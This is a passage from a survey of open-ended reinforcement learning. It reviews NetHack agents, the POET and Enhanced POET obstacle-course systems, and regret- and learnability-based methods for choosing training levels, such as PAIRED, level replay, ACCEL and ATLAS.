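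Better methods and much more training helped, but agents still did not finish the game. In *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2025) trained agents for 30 billion steps using a controller that switches between simpler behaviours. These agents clearly beat agents without a controller. In *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to 40 billion steps. They rewarded exploration and let the controller mix in four other rewards that people had chosen, including ones for eating and finding better armour. Their agents reached early landmarks more reliably than previous agents, but these landmarks were still in roughly the first ten levels, and the learning curve had flattened. Agents have got further in some smaller generated games. *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax* (Cornelisse,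 2026) reports 71% of the maximum return in one such game, Craftax, after 20 billion steps.

A language model has since won NetHack. In *An LLM Beat NetHack* (2026), a blogger named Kenny describes how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ascended (won the game) on 21 September 2026, at its third attempt and after 37,140 turns. The model wrote its own harness, the software that connects it to the game and stores its notes, and could consult outside material, including NetHack's source code. *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, November 2026) reported ascensions by the software company Antithesis.

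Tools and memory seem to have helped a great deal. On the *BALROG* leaderboard, where models have no tools and see only their last 16 observations, GPT-6 Astra's best game scored 20.6%. The score estimates how often human players who reach the same point go on to win. In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave an older model, GPT-5.6, coding tools and a searchable record of everything it had done. Its best first game scored 25.7%, and its best result within five consecutive games was 40.8%. All five games used the same seed, so some of that improvement may have come from knowing the dungeon.

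GPT-6 Astra's win shows that an AI system can now finish the game, but it doesn't show that a system can learn to do so by training on generated dungeons. The model began with knowledge drawn from human writing and could look up the rules, while the agents that learned only by playing stalled in the early levels. Kenny's result is also a single win, with a dwarven Valkyrie. Küttler and colleagues had proposed calling the environment solved when agents could win ten times in a row, in unfamiliar dungeons and with randomly assigned characters.

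### Robustness within fixed rules

Agents trained on enough generated levels, with a suitable network, could handle new levels from the same generator almost as well as those they had practised on. They did not always do as well on levels from elsewhere. Justesen and colleagues' Frogs agents won 57% of the hardest generated levels but none of the games they played on five levels designed by people, even though the rules were identical. Their Solarfox agents, however, coped well with hand-designed levels. The difference appears to depend on how closely a generator's levels resemble the ones people make.

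None of these generators was designed to invent new rules or goals. Each of the 16 Procgen games has its own hand-written generator and scoring, and Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on each game separately. NetHack is a richer source of challenges because people have spent decades adding to it. Its generator can rearrange those additions, but new mechanics have to come from its developers. Their latest major version includes more than 3,100 fixes and changes, according to *NetHack 5.0.0 released* (2026).

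In notes from a workshop on open-ended learning, Kevin Frans hypothesized that a strong learning algorithm will produce intelligence if it has a rich enough set of tasks. He thought the algorithms were already strong and the tasks "quite bad". On that view, the next step was to enlarge the set of tasks.

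## POET: obstacle courses that evolve with their walkers, 2019 to 2020

In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) at Uber AI Labs set out to build one algorithm that would keep inventing problems and solving them, in principle forever. POET makes new levels by altering ones that its agents have already learned to handle, whereas the generators behind games such as CoinRun build every level from scratch. The team tested POET on obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker.

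### The walker and its courses

The walker moves through a two-dimensional world. It has motors at its hips and knees and ten sensors that measure the distance to the terrain. A small neural network reads these sensors, along with the positions and speeds of the walker's parts, and controls the four motors. The walker earns points for moving forward and loses a few for tilting its body or using a lot of force. A fall costs 100 points and ends the attempt. Wang and colleagues count a course as solved if the walker reaches the far end with at least 230 points, which requires reasonably efficient walking.

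POET describes each course with a short list of numbers: a range of stump heights, a range of gap widths, the height and number of any stairs, and the roughness of the ground. It stores a random seed with each list.

### How a run proceeds

A run starts with a single pair, a flat course and an untrained walker. POET then repeats five operations, training the walkers at every iteration and performing the others at intervals.

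1. Mutate courses. POET picks courses whose walkers score at least 200 and randomly changes some of their numbers, for example by making the stumps a little higher. It produces up to 512 new courses and gives each one a copy of its parent's walker.
2. Remove courses that are too easy or too hard. POET discards a new course if the copied walker scores below 50 or above 300 on it.
3. Prefer novel courses. POET ranks the remaining courses by how much they differ from every course the run has admitted so far. The novelty of a course E is N(E) = (1/5) Σ ‖e(E) − e(Eⱼ)‖, where e(E) is its list of numbers and the sum covers the five most similar earlier courses. The most novel courses join the population, and the oldest leave when it is full.
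4. Train each walker on its own course. POET tries 512 slightly altered copies of the walker's network, then shifts the network towards the alterations that scored well. This method is called evolution strategies.
5. Transfer walkers. POET tries every walker on every other course, both as it is and after one step of training there. If a visitor outscores the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over the course.

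The limits of 50 and 300 serve much the same purpose as learnability. Unlike minimal criterion coevolution, POET can keep a course that no walker can finish yet, as long as one makes some progress on it.

### A stepping stone

Researchers in this field call a solution a stepping stone if it helps with a different problem from the one it was developed for. Transfer is meant to find stepping stones, and Wang and colleagues describe one in detail.

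A walker on flat ground had learned to move forward while kneeling. At iteration 400, POET mutated the flat course to create a second course with small stumps, and started a copy of the walker there. The copy often stumbled, but over several hundred iterations it learned to stand up and jump over the stumps. At iteration 1,175, POET tested the standing walker on the original flat course, where it outscored the kneeling walker and replaced it.

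The kneeling gait was a local optimum: small changes did not improve it, although a better gait existed. Wang and colleagues trained the kneeling walker on flat ground for another 3,000 iterations without transfer, and its gait did not change substantially. It reached 309 points, while the standing walker reached 349 with the same amount of computation. The standing gait came from training on a course with stumps, which a person designing a curriculum for flat ground would have had little reason to include.

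### Whether simpler training would have worked

Wang and colleagues tested whether POET's added complexity was necessary by comparing it with three simpler procedures. The simplest was to train a new walker directly on a difficult course. They tried this five times on each of five courses that POET had created and solved, using the same training algorithm. The best score was 39.6, far below the 230 needed to solve a course. The walkers had learned to stop in front of obstacles, because standing still avoids the penalty for falling.

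Wang and colleagues next tried a direct-path curriculum, which started on flat ground and gradually enlarged the obstacles until they matched a target course. The walker moved to the next course each time it scored 200. To grade the targets, they set high thresholds for stump height, gap width and roughness. A target was "challenging" if it passed one threshold, "very challenging" if it passed two, and "extremely challenging" if it passed all three. The curriculum often solved the challenging targets but failed on the two harder grades.

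Finally, they ran POET three more times with transfer turned off. None of these runs solved any extremely challenging courses, while every run with transfer solved some.

The test without transfer is the most informative because it removes only one part of the system. The other two comparisons favour POET, since every target was a course that POET had already solved. They show that POET can solve courses that more direct training fails to solve, but not that it could solve a course someone chose in advance. Wang and colleagues say that it cannot guarantee this. The curriculum also received only as much computation as POET had spent on the target and its ancestors, whereas a full POET run has to train a whole population of walkers, which took about ten days on 256 processor cores.

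### Enhanced POET

In the first version of POET, every type of obstacle had a maximum size, so the difficulty could eventually "max out". *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced the list of obstacle sizes with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position as input and outputs the height of the ground there. Running the network at one position after another produces a whole course. The first networks are very simple and produce flat or sloping ground. Mutations then add units and connections, and the terrain becomes more intricate. In theory, such networks can produce any landscape at any level of detail.

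This change left POET without a way to measure novelty, because there is no obvious distance between two networks of different shapes. Enhanced POET therefore compares courses by how the walkers rank on them. It runs all the current and archived walkers on each course and clips very low and very high scores, so that differences among walkers that all fail badly or all do very well don't count. It then ranks the walkers and rescales the ranks to between −0.5 and 0.5. The distance between two courses is the Euclidean distance between their lists of ranks.

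Suppose three walkers rank A, B, C on flat ground, which gives them ranks of (0.5, 0, −0.5). A gentle slope that keeps this order is at distance 0 from flat ground, however different it looks. C walks with one leg raised, which wastes energy on flat ground but helps it step over stumps. If a course with stumps puts C first and A last, the ranks become (−0.5, 0, 0.5), and the distance from flat ground is √(1² + 0² + 1²), or about 1.41. This is a partial answer to Compton's oatmeal problem, because a course counts as new only if it changes which ways of walking work best.

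The new measure uses no information about stumps or gaps, so it also works in other domains. On the original type of course, it produced the same variety and difficulty as the hand-designed measure but needed about 82% more computation.

Wang and colleagues made transfer stricter by requiring a visitor to beat the best of the resident's last five scores, both before and after a step of training. Visitors then replaced residents in 22% of attempts, down from about 50%, and POET reached the same results with a fifth less computation. Many of the earlier transfers had probably resulted from lucky scores rather than real improvements.

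### ANNECS and the plateau

Wang and colleagues also needed a way to tell whether a run was still inventing anything. They proposed ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved, where "environment" means a course. A course adds one to the count if it meets two conditions:

- When POET creates it, the course is neither too easy nor too hard, judged against all the walkers that the run has produced so far.
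- A walker in the run eventually solves it.

A run therefore gets no credit for courses that its existing walkers find easy, or for impossible ones.

| | POET (2019) | Enhanced POET (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Description of a course | List of obstacle sizes | Neural network that draws the ground |
| Measure of novelty | Difference in obstacle sizes | Difference in how walkers rank |
| Active courses | 20 | 40 |
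| Length of a run | Up to 25,200 iterations | 60,000 iterations |
| Computing time per run | About 10 days on 256 cores | About 12 days on 750 cores |
| Main runs | 3 | 5 |

For the 2020 paper, Wang and colleagues also ran the original version for longer and compared its count with the enhanced version's. The counts were similar at first, but the original's levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. The enhanced version's climbed almost linearly for the whole run, slightly more slowly after 30,000.

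Wang and colleagues attribute the original's plateau to its course descriptions, which allowed only a few types of regular obstacle. The comparison alone doesn't prove this, because the two versions also differ in their novelty measure and transfer rule. But neither change increased variety or difficulty when tested separately on the original courses, so the limited descriptions remain the most likely cause. The enhanced version appears to have slowed because its courses had become harder and walkers needed more training before their courses qualified to produce offspring.

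Wang and colleagues also repeated the earlier controls on 15 target courses taken from the early, middle and late parts of the five runs. One control trained walkers directly on the target. The other began with flat ground and raised the terrain towards its full height in steps of 2%. They tried each control with evolution strategies and with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and made five attempts with each combination. The controls solved early courses and some middle ones, but did significantly worse than POET on the middle courses and solved none of the late ones.

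### Whether the invention was unbounded

*Enhanced POET* claims "unbounded invention" in its subtitle. The ANNECS count was still rising when the runs ended, so these experiments did not find the system's limit, but Wang and colleagues thought a limit was inevitable. They expected such a simple world to eventually run out of new courses that the walker could physically cross, and ANNECS would then stop rising. They attributed this limit to the domain and argued that the algorithm itself could continue as long as there was something left to discover.

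That distinction is reasonable, but it leaves people with the hardest part of the problem, which is supplying a domain that never runs out. In POET, people supplied the physics, the walker's body, the scoring and the limits on difficulty. The networks that generate the terrain enlarged the task space enormously, but every task is still to walk from left to right. *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (2022) predicts that any simulator of this kind will eventually plateau.

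A rising ANNECS count also doesn't mean that any walker is becoming more capable overall. Wang and colleagues took the walkers from the first 80 courses solved in one run and tested each walker on all 80. Each was a specialist that could solve its own course but usually failed on courses created much later and had only limited success on earlier ones.

Specialisation may even make the ANNECS count easier to raise. If each walker in a run handles only a narrow range of terrain, a modest variation can be difficult for all of them and so count as new, even though a single walker with broader skills might find it trivial. ANNECS also does not measure whether a new course is interesting, which *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) later tried to assess by asking a language model.

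Neither POET paper reports testing the walkers on a fixed set of outside tasks. The walkers learned to cross terrain that walkers trained by other methods could not, but the papers do not show that general walking ability kept improving as the number of solved courses grew.

### Tests of generality

A later experiment did include new courses. In *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-ended Environment*, Stensby, Ellefsen and Glette (2021) let the walkers' leg sizes evolve along with their networks. They compared POET with a hand-made curriculum that rotated through five courses, one flat and four with a single type of obstacle each, and raised the difficulty as the walkers improved. They ran each method ten times.

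POET maintained a greater variety of bodies, and its walkers did better on flat ground and on courses close to those they had trained on. But on the hardest unfamiliar courses, the walkers from the hand-made curriculum did better. Constant rotation among five courses had forced them into a cautious gait that worked on all of them. The result doesn't settle what POET could do with more computation. Each run used about 1,900 processor hours, against roughly 60,000 for one of the original POET runs, and Stensby and colleagues note that their POET runs never reached very difficult courses.

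A more serious challenge came from ACCEL, a method that trains one walker on many levels and gradually edits the levels that expose its weaknesses. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) reports that ACCEL produced and solved courses about as difficult as POET's with less than 0.5% of the simulation steps. In separate, longer runs that used POET's original obstacle types, the ACCEL walker completed 12% of attempts on newly generated, extremely challenging courses, compared with 1% and 2% for walkers trained with two other methods for choosing levels.

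This weakens the suggestion in the *Enhanced POET* paper that no other viable method could teach such skills from scratch. But it does not show that ACCEL can replace POET, because the ACCEL walkers rarely succeeded on six courses reconstructed from POET's results. The comparison was also uneven, since a POET walker had to solve one fixed layout, while the ACCEL walkers faced a new layout with the same obstacle settings on every attempt. POET seems better suited to finding a specialist for one extreme course, and ACCEL to training a walker that can handle many courses.

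### Other limits found in later versions

The most direct follow-up suggests that the learner can limit progress even when the courses do not run out. In *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-ended Learning* (2022), Nasir, Beukman and colleagues ran Enhanced POET with 20 active courses instead of 40. Its ANNECS count grew more slowly after about 13,000 iterations, which they attribute to the walkers' fixed network size. A version with smaller fixed networks did much worse. When the networks could add units and connections as they evolved, the best version's count kept rising at a steady rate.

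The walkers with growing networks also seem to have been less specialised. Nasir and colleagues tested walkers from each version on 60 recent courses made by the other versions, and the best version with growing networks left only 10% unsolved. But the evidence is thin, because the computing needed, 50,000 to 200,000 processor hours per run, limited them to two runs of each version, and the growing networks were also trained with a different algorithm.

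*Co-generation of game levels and game-playing agents* (Dharna, Togelius and Soros, 2020) adapted POET to versions of the video games Zelda and Solarfox. The resulting system, PINSKY, generated many levels that its agents did not solve. It accepted a level if a random player could not win it but a search program that planned ahead could. The agents solved 84.8% of the accepted Solarfox levels and 64% of the Zelda levels with one door, but only 12.7% of the Zelda levels with several doors.

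Part of the problem was the scoring, because Zelda agents could earn more points by killing monsters than by winning. One agent took the key, killed a monster and then swung its sword indefinitely. When Dharna and colleagues rewarded only quick wins and penalised deaths, the agents solved 83% and 90% of the levels in two runs with single-door levels, and 29% of the levels with several doors.

The system also tended to lose levels of suitable difficulty as it ran, because mutations added complexity more often than they removed it and the oldest, simplest levels left the population first. PINSKY's filter probably made this worse. Unlike POET's filter, which checks the learner's own score, it accepts levels that a search program can win, and these may still be far too hard for the agent that has to learn them.

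Transfer mattered in these games too. *Transfer Dynamics in Emergent Evolutionary Curricula* (Dharna, Hoover and colleagues, 2022) traced how PINSKY's agents moved between branches of the family tree of levels. Such moves were rare, but the system's success depended on them.

Aki, Ikeda and colleagues (2024) observed in *LLM-POET* that difficulty in POET-style systems tends to reach an upper limit. They replaced the evolving networks that draw the courses with a language model, GPT-3.5, which they first trained on courses that people had built and captioned by hand. The model could then draw a course from a description such as "environment with many holes", and produce variations by altering the description. The learners were simulated soft robots.

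To measure the benefit of evolving courses and robots together, Aki and colleagues compared each robot's score with the best score that ordinary training achieved on the same course. The average advantage was 1.11 points with the language model and 0.83 with the drawing networks, an increase of 34%. But each figure had an uncertainty of 0.42 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The runs also lasted only 100 rounds and produced nearly the same number of courses, 97 and 95, which is too little evidence to show whether a language model removes the upper limit or only raises it.

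Researchers have since extended the idea beyond obstacle courses. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of systems that develop together with their surroundings, groups POET with recent programs that generate practice environments for tool-using agents.

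## Choosing levels by regret: unsupervised environment design, 2020 to 2026

POET used score limits that its designers set by hand to decide which courses were worth training on, and it had to train a population of specialist walkers. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) looked for a way to choose levels for a single learner in any environment, without such limits. They named this problem unsupervised environment design and proposed choosing levels by regret.

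The developer supplies an environment with free parameters, such as the positions of the walls, the goal and the starting point in a maze. A teacher, which may be a neural network or a sampling rule, produces a level by setting these parameters. A student trains on that level, and most teachers use the student's results to choose the next one. The teacher can produce only the levels that the developer's parameters allow.

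### Why failure is a bad target

Domain randomisation, the simplest teacher, draws every parameter at random, regardless of the student's performance. In a maze, blocks scattered at random rarely form corridors, so the student gets little practice at navigating them.

A second kind of teacher earns more reward the worse the student does. This favors harder levels, but the surest way to make a student fail is to build a level that nobody can solve. Dennis and colleagues trained such a teacher to build mazes, and its reward favored mazes with unreachable goals.

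Regret removes that incentive. If θ is a level, π is the student's current policy (its way of choosing actions) and U is the expected score, then

Regret(π, θ) = U(best possible policy on θ) − U(π on θ)

Three levels show the difference:

| Level | Best possible score | Student's score | Teacher's reward for failure (minus the student's score) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
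| Half-learned | 1 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| Mastered | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

A teacher rewarded for the student's failure picks the impossible level. Rewarding it for regret instead leads it to pick the half-learned level, the only one of the three where the student can improve.

Regret differs from learnability, though. On a solvable level that a student either passes or fails, regret is 1−p, where p is the student's solve rate. Regret is therefore highest when the student never succeeds, even though learnability is zero in that case.

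### The minimax regret result

Dennis and colleagues treated the teacher and student as opponents in a game. The teacher tries to raise the student's regret, and the student tries to lower it. The game is at equilibrium when neither can do better by changing its behaviour alone. Dennis and colleagues proved that, at equilibrium, the student follows a minimax regret policy, meaning that no other policy has a smaller worst-case regret across all the levels.

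Suppose success and failure are clearly separated, with every success scoring between 0.9 and 1 and every failure scoring 0. Suppose also that some policy can solve every solvable level. That policy's regret never exceeds 0.1, while a policy that fails even one solvable level has a regret of at least 0.9 there. Minimising worst-case regret therefore produces a student that solves every solvable level.

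The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach equilibrium. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that several agents learning at once may never reach one, and no later version of the theory has solved this problem.

The theory also does not guarantee that learning continues after equilibrium, when the teacher's mix of levels stops changing. In the theory's best case, the student has also become as good as possible on every level, so regret is zero everywhere and no level can improve the student further.

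### Regret that cannot be removed

Learning can also stop while the student still has plenty to learn. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a T-shaped maze whose goal is at the end of either the left or the right arm, but the student cannot see which. The student gains 1 point for choosing correctly and loses 1 for choosing wrongly, so guessing earns 0 on average. A policy that happened to choose the correct arm would earn 1, so the maze has a regret of 1 that practice cannot reduce.

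Suppose the teacher can also offer ordinary mazes, where the reward is at most 0.9. Regret on these mazes can never exceed 0.9, so a teacher that maximises regret will keep offering T-mazes, half with the goal on the left and half with it on the right. The student may hardly ever see the ordinary mazes, even though it could learn to solve them.

Beukman and colleagues ran this experiment using exact regret. The student trained almost exclusively on T-mazes and did poorly on held-out ordinary mazes. In another test, the student had to pull the correct one of 64 levers. Some levels revealed the answer, while others hid it and were worth ten times as much. Regret-based training concentrated on the levels that hid the answer, where no student can do better than guessing. The student then failed on levels that revealed the answer because it had almost never practised them.

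Their remedy, ReMiDi, trains the student in rounds. The first round minimises worst-case regret as usual. The next round sets aside the levels the first teacher chose, along with any the student cannot tell apart from them. It trains on the rest without changing what the student does in situations already covered. Repeating this keeps the original guarantee and improves the student elsewhere. In the lever game, ReMiDi's student always pulled the right lever when it could see the answer.

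Beukman and colleagues built these environments to contain regret that cannot be removed, which they say had not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason is that a single policy can often do well on every level. Another is that practical methods only estimate regret, and their errors happen to lead them away from levels where it cannot be removed.

### PAIRED

Calculating regret exactly requires the best possible score on every level, which is usually unknown. PAIRED, the method that Dennis and colleagues introduced with their theory, estimates it by training a second student, called the antagonist. The first student is the protagonist. One round has four steps:

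1. The teacher, itself a neural network, builds a maze by placing the protagonist's starting point, then the goal, then one block at a time.
2. Both students attempt the maze several times.
3. The system estimates regret as the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score.
4. The teacher and the antagonist receive this estimate as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative.

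An impossible maze gives the teacher no reward, since both students score zero. The teacher's reward is highest for mazes that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot. Among these, easier mazes tend to give more reward, because students score more for reaching the goal quickly. As the protagonist masters easy mazes, the teacher has to build harder ones.

In training, the mazes that the protagonist could solve grew steadily longer, while the two comparison teachers produced no such growth. Dennis and colleagues then tested the students on mazes they had never seen. All methods did reasonably well on the easy ones. The results on two difficult mazes designed by people were as follows:

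| Teacher | Labyrinth solved | Maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 0% | 0% |
| Reward for the student's failure | 10% | 0% |
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |

PAIRED was the only method that could solve both, but it still failed most of the time. Its regret estimate can also mislead, because a level on which two students perform differently is not necessarily instructive. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) found in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* that, in a car-racing environment, PAIRED often produced simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist. The teacher also learns slowly, so the student may have changed by the time the teacher has adapted to its weaknesses.

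### Prioritised level replay

A teacher can select levels without building them. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) takes levels from an ordinary random generator and tracks which ones are worth revisiting. At the start of each episode, it either draws a new level or replays an old one. After the episode, it scores the level based on how wrong the student's predictions of its own future reward were.

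The size of these errors is a rough guide to what the student can still learn. Its predictions are least reliable on levels it solves only some of the time, since it correctly predicts failure on hopeless levels and success on mastered ones.

Scores go out of date as the student improves, so the method also favours levels it hasn't used recently. The chance of replaying level i is

P(i) = (1 − ρ) × P_score(i) + ρ × P_stale(i)

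P_score depends on a level's rank, P_stale is proportional to the number of episodes since the level last appeared, and ρ sets the balance between them. Suppose the method has stored three levels, gives each a score weight of one divided by its rank, and uses ρ = 0.1:

| Level's rank by score | Episodes since last use | P_score | P_stale | Chance of replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 55% | 10% | 50% |
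| 2 | 30 | 27% | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | 60 | 18% | 60% | 22% |

Replay significantly improved scores on new levels in 10 of the 16 Procgen games and in two sets of mazes made of connected rooms. Combined with a method that varies the images the student sees, it raised the average Procgen test score to more than 76% above that of standard training. The random level generator stayed the same, so replay's own gains came from changing which levels the student trained on and how often.

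The 2021 paper by Jiang, Dennis and colleagues connected replay to the theory of regret by treating replay as a game with two teachers, one that draws levels at random and one that selects the best of them. The random teacher weakens the guarantee on worst-case regret. If scores range from 0 to 1, a student that does a tenth of its training on random levels could, at equilibrium, have a worst-case regret up to 0.2 above the minimum.

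This suggested an odd improvement, which was to train on less data. In the robust version of replay, the student still plays each new random level so that the method can score it, but learns only from levels that the method has chosen to replay. Jiang and colleagues also replaced the original score with two estimates of regret:

- Maximum Monte Carlo takes the highest score the student has ever achieved on the level and subtracts the score it currently predicts.
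- Positive value loss averages the occasions on which things went better than the student had predicted, and ignores those on which they went worse.

Students trained this way outperformed those trained with PAIRED or the original replay method on human-designed mazes and on tracks modelled on Formula 1 circuits. Level replay has since become a standard component. DeepMind used it to train its AdA agents in generated 3D games, and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses it to choose among stored levels.

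### ACCEL

Replay can only select from levels the random generator produces. A maze with a long winding corridor needs many blocks in the right places, and random placement almost never achieves that. ACCEL, the method that did well against POET on walking courses, reaches such levels through small, successive changes. It replays a level with high estimated regret, makes a few random edits to it, and lets the student try the result. If the edited level also has high regret, ACCEL stores it and may edit it again later.

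ACCEL's method is close to POET's mutation of courses, but it trains one student instead of a population. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* points out that this removes the need to choose an agent afterwards, and that a single desktop graphics card is enough for training. The regret estimate also replaces POET's hand-set score limits. On the walking courses, ACCEL's student generalized better than students trained with two other methods of choosing levels, though it still failed most attempts at the hardest courses.

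### When regret estimates favour mastered levels

By 2024, most of the evidence for these methods came from maze and walking tasks. Rutherford and colleagues tested them on JaxNav, a simulation in which wheeled robots steer towards a goal using laser measurements of the distance to nearby obstacles. With four robots moving at once, the leading methods, including replay and ACCEL, did no better than domain randomisation.

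To find out why, Rutherford and colleagues took a student trained with level replay in the single-robot version. They collected 2,500 levels, with the student's solve rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and calculated both common regret estimates for each. Maximum Monte Carlo did not correlate with learnability and rose slightly with the solve rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it was so noisy that it also gave high scores to many levels the student had already mastered. The methods were therefore spending much of their training on levels from which the student had little left to learn.

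Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the student's poor predictions are the cause. Both estimates depend on the student predicting how well it will do, which is hard for a robot that sees only its immediate surroundings. Regret itself worked very well when they restricted the choice to solvable levels and used the true failure rate as the score. Without that restriction it did badly, because it selected impossible levels.

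Their remedy, Sampling for Learnability, doesn't estimate regret. With its default settings, it works as follows:

1. Generate 5,000 random levels and let the student attempt each one repeatedly.
2. Calculate p(1−p) for every level and keep the 1,000 highest.
3. Train for 50 rounds on batches drawn half from these levels and half from new random ones.
4. Throw the collection away and start again with the improved student.

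| Environment | Result of sampling by learnability |
|---|---|
| JaxNav, one robot | Similar to other methods on average, but more reliable on each method's worst levels |
| JaxNav, four robots | Clearly better than every other method, on both random and hand-designed levels |
| Minigrid mazes | Similar to most methods on hand-designed mazes, but better on the worst random ones |
| XLand-Minigrid, where rules vary between levels | Better than replay and domain randomisation |

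The extra attempts in the first step take time, so Rutherford and colleagues gave the method fewer training updates in the single-robot and XLand-Minigrid tests to keep the comparison fair. The attempts add little time in their simulators, which run very quickly on graphics processors. In a slow environment, the added time could outweigh the benefit.

These results show that a simple selection rule can beat more elaborate ones, but in two of the four environments the improvement was mainly that the student failed less often on awkward levels of a familiar kind. Learnability, like regret, can also favor levels on which the student cannot improve. Beukman and colleagues' T-maze, like the coin-toss question, gets the top learnability score because guessing succeeds half the time. Sampling half of each batch at random at least ensures that the student still sees other levels.

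*Kinetix* (2024) tried learnability sampling in a much more varied task space. Its generator assembles two-dimensional machines from shapes, joints, motors and thrusters, and the goal is always to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching a red one. Depending on the parts, this can amount to walking, grasping or playing a simple video game. After training on tens of millions of generated levels, a single agent could solve some unfamiliar levels designed by people. When trained further on particular levels, it also did better than agents trained from scratch and learned some levels that they could not. This ability is broader than maze-solving, but much of the breadth came from the set of parts that people had supplied.

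### Rare levels and larger mazes

Learnability sampling did not remain the best rule in every environment. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) added a key and a locked door to the standard maze. In most random mazes the student can walk around the door, but in a small share the door blocks every route to the goal, so the student has to fetch the key first. On test mazes that all required the key, students trained with learnability sampling did poorly, and those trained by replay with either of the usual regret estimates did extremely poorly.

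Mead and colleagues suggest that learnability discards too much information because it depends only on whether the student succeeded, not on what happened during the attempt. Their new estimate, Maximised Negative Advantage, measures how far the student's predicted score falls when a promising attempt goes wrong. Suppose the student predicts a score of 0.5 at the start, then 0.8, then 0.2. If it received no reward between the last two predictions, and ignoring any discount for delay, that counts as a fall of 0.6. The estimate combines such falls over different lengths of time and averages them across the attempt. It is set to zero if the student has never solved the level, to avoid favouring impossible levels. With this estimate, replay went from one of the worst methods on the key mazes to the best of the existing methods.

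Mead and colleagues also returned to PAIRED's idea of a teacher that learns to build levels. PAIRED's teacher places every block before the students start and then receives one number for the whole maze, so it is hard to work out which blocks mattered. Their new teacher, DEGen, builds each part of the maze only when it comes into the student's view, and receives separate feedback for each part. DEGen did better than all the other methods on the key mazes. When they enlarged the training mazes from 13 by 13 squares to 17 by 17 and 21 by 21, every method they tested did worse, but DEGen's lead grew. At those sizes, random generators were even less likely to produce a maze that required the key.

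However, DEGen takes about four times as long to train as replay or ACCEL. Its success also depends on knowing which parameters affect what the student can see at each moment. These are easy to identify in a grid but much harder in a 3D game or with a real robot.

Li, Tio and Varakantham (2026), in *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning*, question a different assumption, that the teacher can try out as many levels on the student as it likes. Their teacher tracks the student's scores on a fixed set of evaluation levels, earning reward when those scores improve and losing some when the improvement is uneven. Because each lesson takes a lot of computation, the teacher also learns from artificial records of student development, generated by a second model. Li and colleagues report better results than earlier methods under a limited number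 of lessons, again on mazes and walkers and in a simple lunar-landing game. The approach makes most sense for training many students, since they can all benefit from the computation used to train the teacher.

### Designing goals and levels together

In nearly all of this work, the goal stays the same while the level changes. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2026) varies both. Its system, ATLAS, creates grids of up to six rooms containing balls, keys, squares and doors, and pairs each grid with a goal of one to five steps, such as going to a ball and then to a red square. A small state machine tracks which steps the student has completed and gives a reward at the end, so every goal has its own verifier.

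Only 2.7% of random pairs of goals and levels were solvable. A goal might, for example, involve opening a red door in a level with no doors. Students trained by domain randomisation solved almost none of the test problems. ATLAS applied robust replay and ACCEL to whole pairs, and both methods did far better. The share of solvable pairs in their stored collections rose towards 100%, although neither method was given information about which pairs were solvable.

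One version of ACCEL started with only single rooms, one object and one-step goals. Edits to the rooms and goals then produced all the complexity, and the final student did about as well as those trained on the full random mixture. This is the clearest case in this line of work of a curriculum growing from almost nothing. But limiting each edit to one change cut performance by about 40%, and disabling edits to either the goals or the levels also reduced it significantly.

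In another test, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues changed the generator so that goals mentioned only objects present in the level. This raised the share of solvable level-goal pairs to 83.4%, and domain randomisation then matched the regret-based methods, solving about 92% of the hand-designed test problems. Regret had helped mainly by filtering out impossible pairs, so a slightly better generator could achieve nearly the same result without it.

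### Growth within the parameters

Several of these students learned skills that carried over somewhat to settings outside their training. Dennis and colleagues tested their students with numbers of blocks outside the training range, and Rutherford and colleagues trained with four robots and included test levels with ten. But the rules, objects and kinds of goal stayed the same throughout. The teachers' parameters gave them no way to add a new object or a new kind of action.

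ATLAS comes closest to inventing tasks, since it composes new goals as well as new levels, but it builds them from a fixed list of objects, colours and commands. Late in training, many of its stored problems had six-room layouts, the largest its random generator produces. A richer space of goals also made learning harder. When Furelos-Blanco and colleagues allowed goals that could be completed in several ways, performance on the hand-designed problems fell by about 35%.

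The experiments therefore provide good evidence that a teacher can help a student master more of a given task space, but little evidence that the student's abilities grow beyond it. Dennis and colleagues expected the approach to matter most in real-world settings that developers cannot model accurately, and thought it might be unnecessary in games where developers can list the important cases. Most later tests have still used small games and simulations. Mead and colleagues suggest replacing the hand-written environment with a world model, a neural network such as DeepMind's Genie that has learned to generate what an agent would see. A teacher could then steer the model towards situations the student handles badly, without a list of parameters. They have not tested this, and such a system would still need a reliable way to tell whether the student had succeeded.

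## XLand and its successor: DeepMind's generated 3D games, 2021 to 2023

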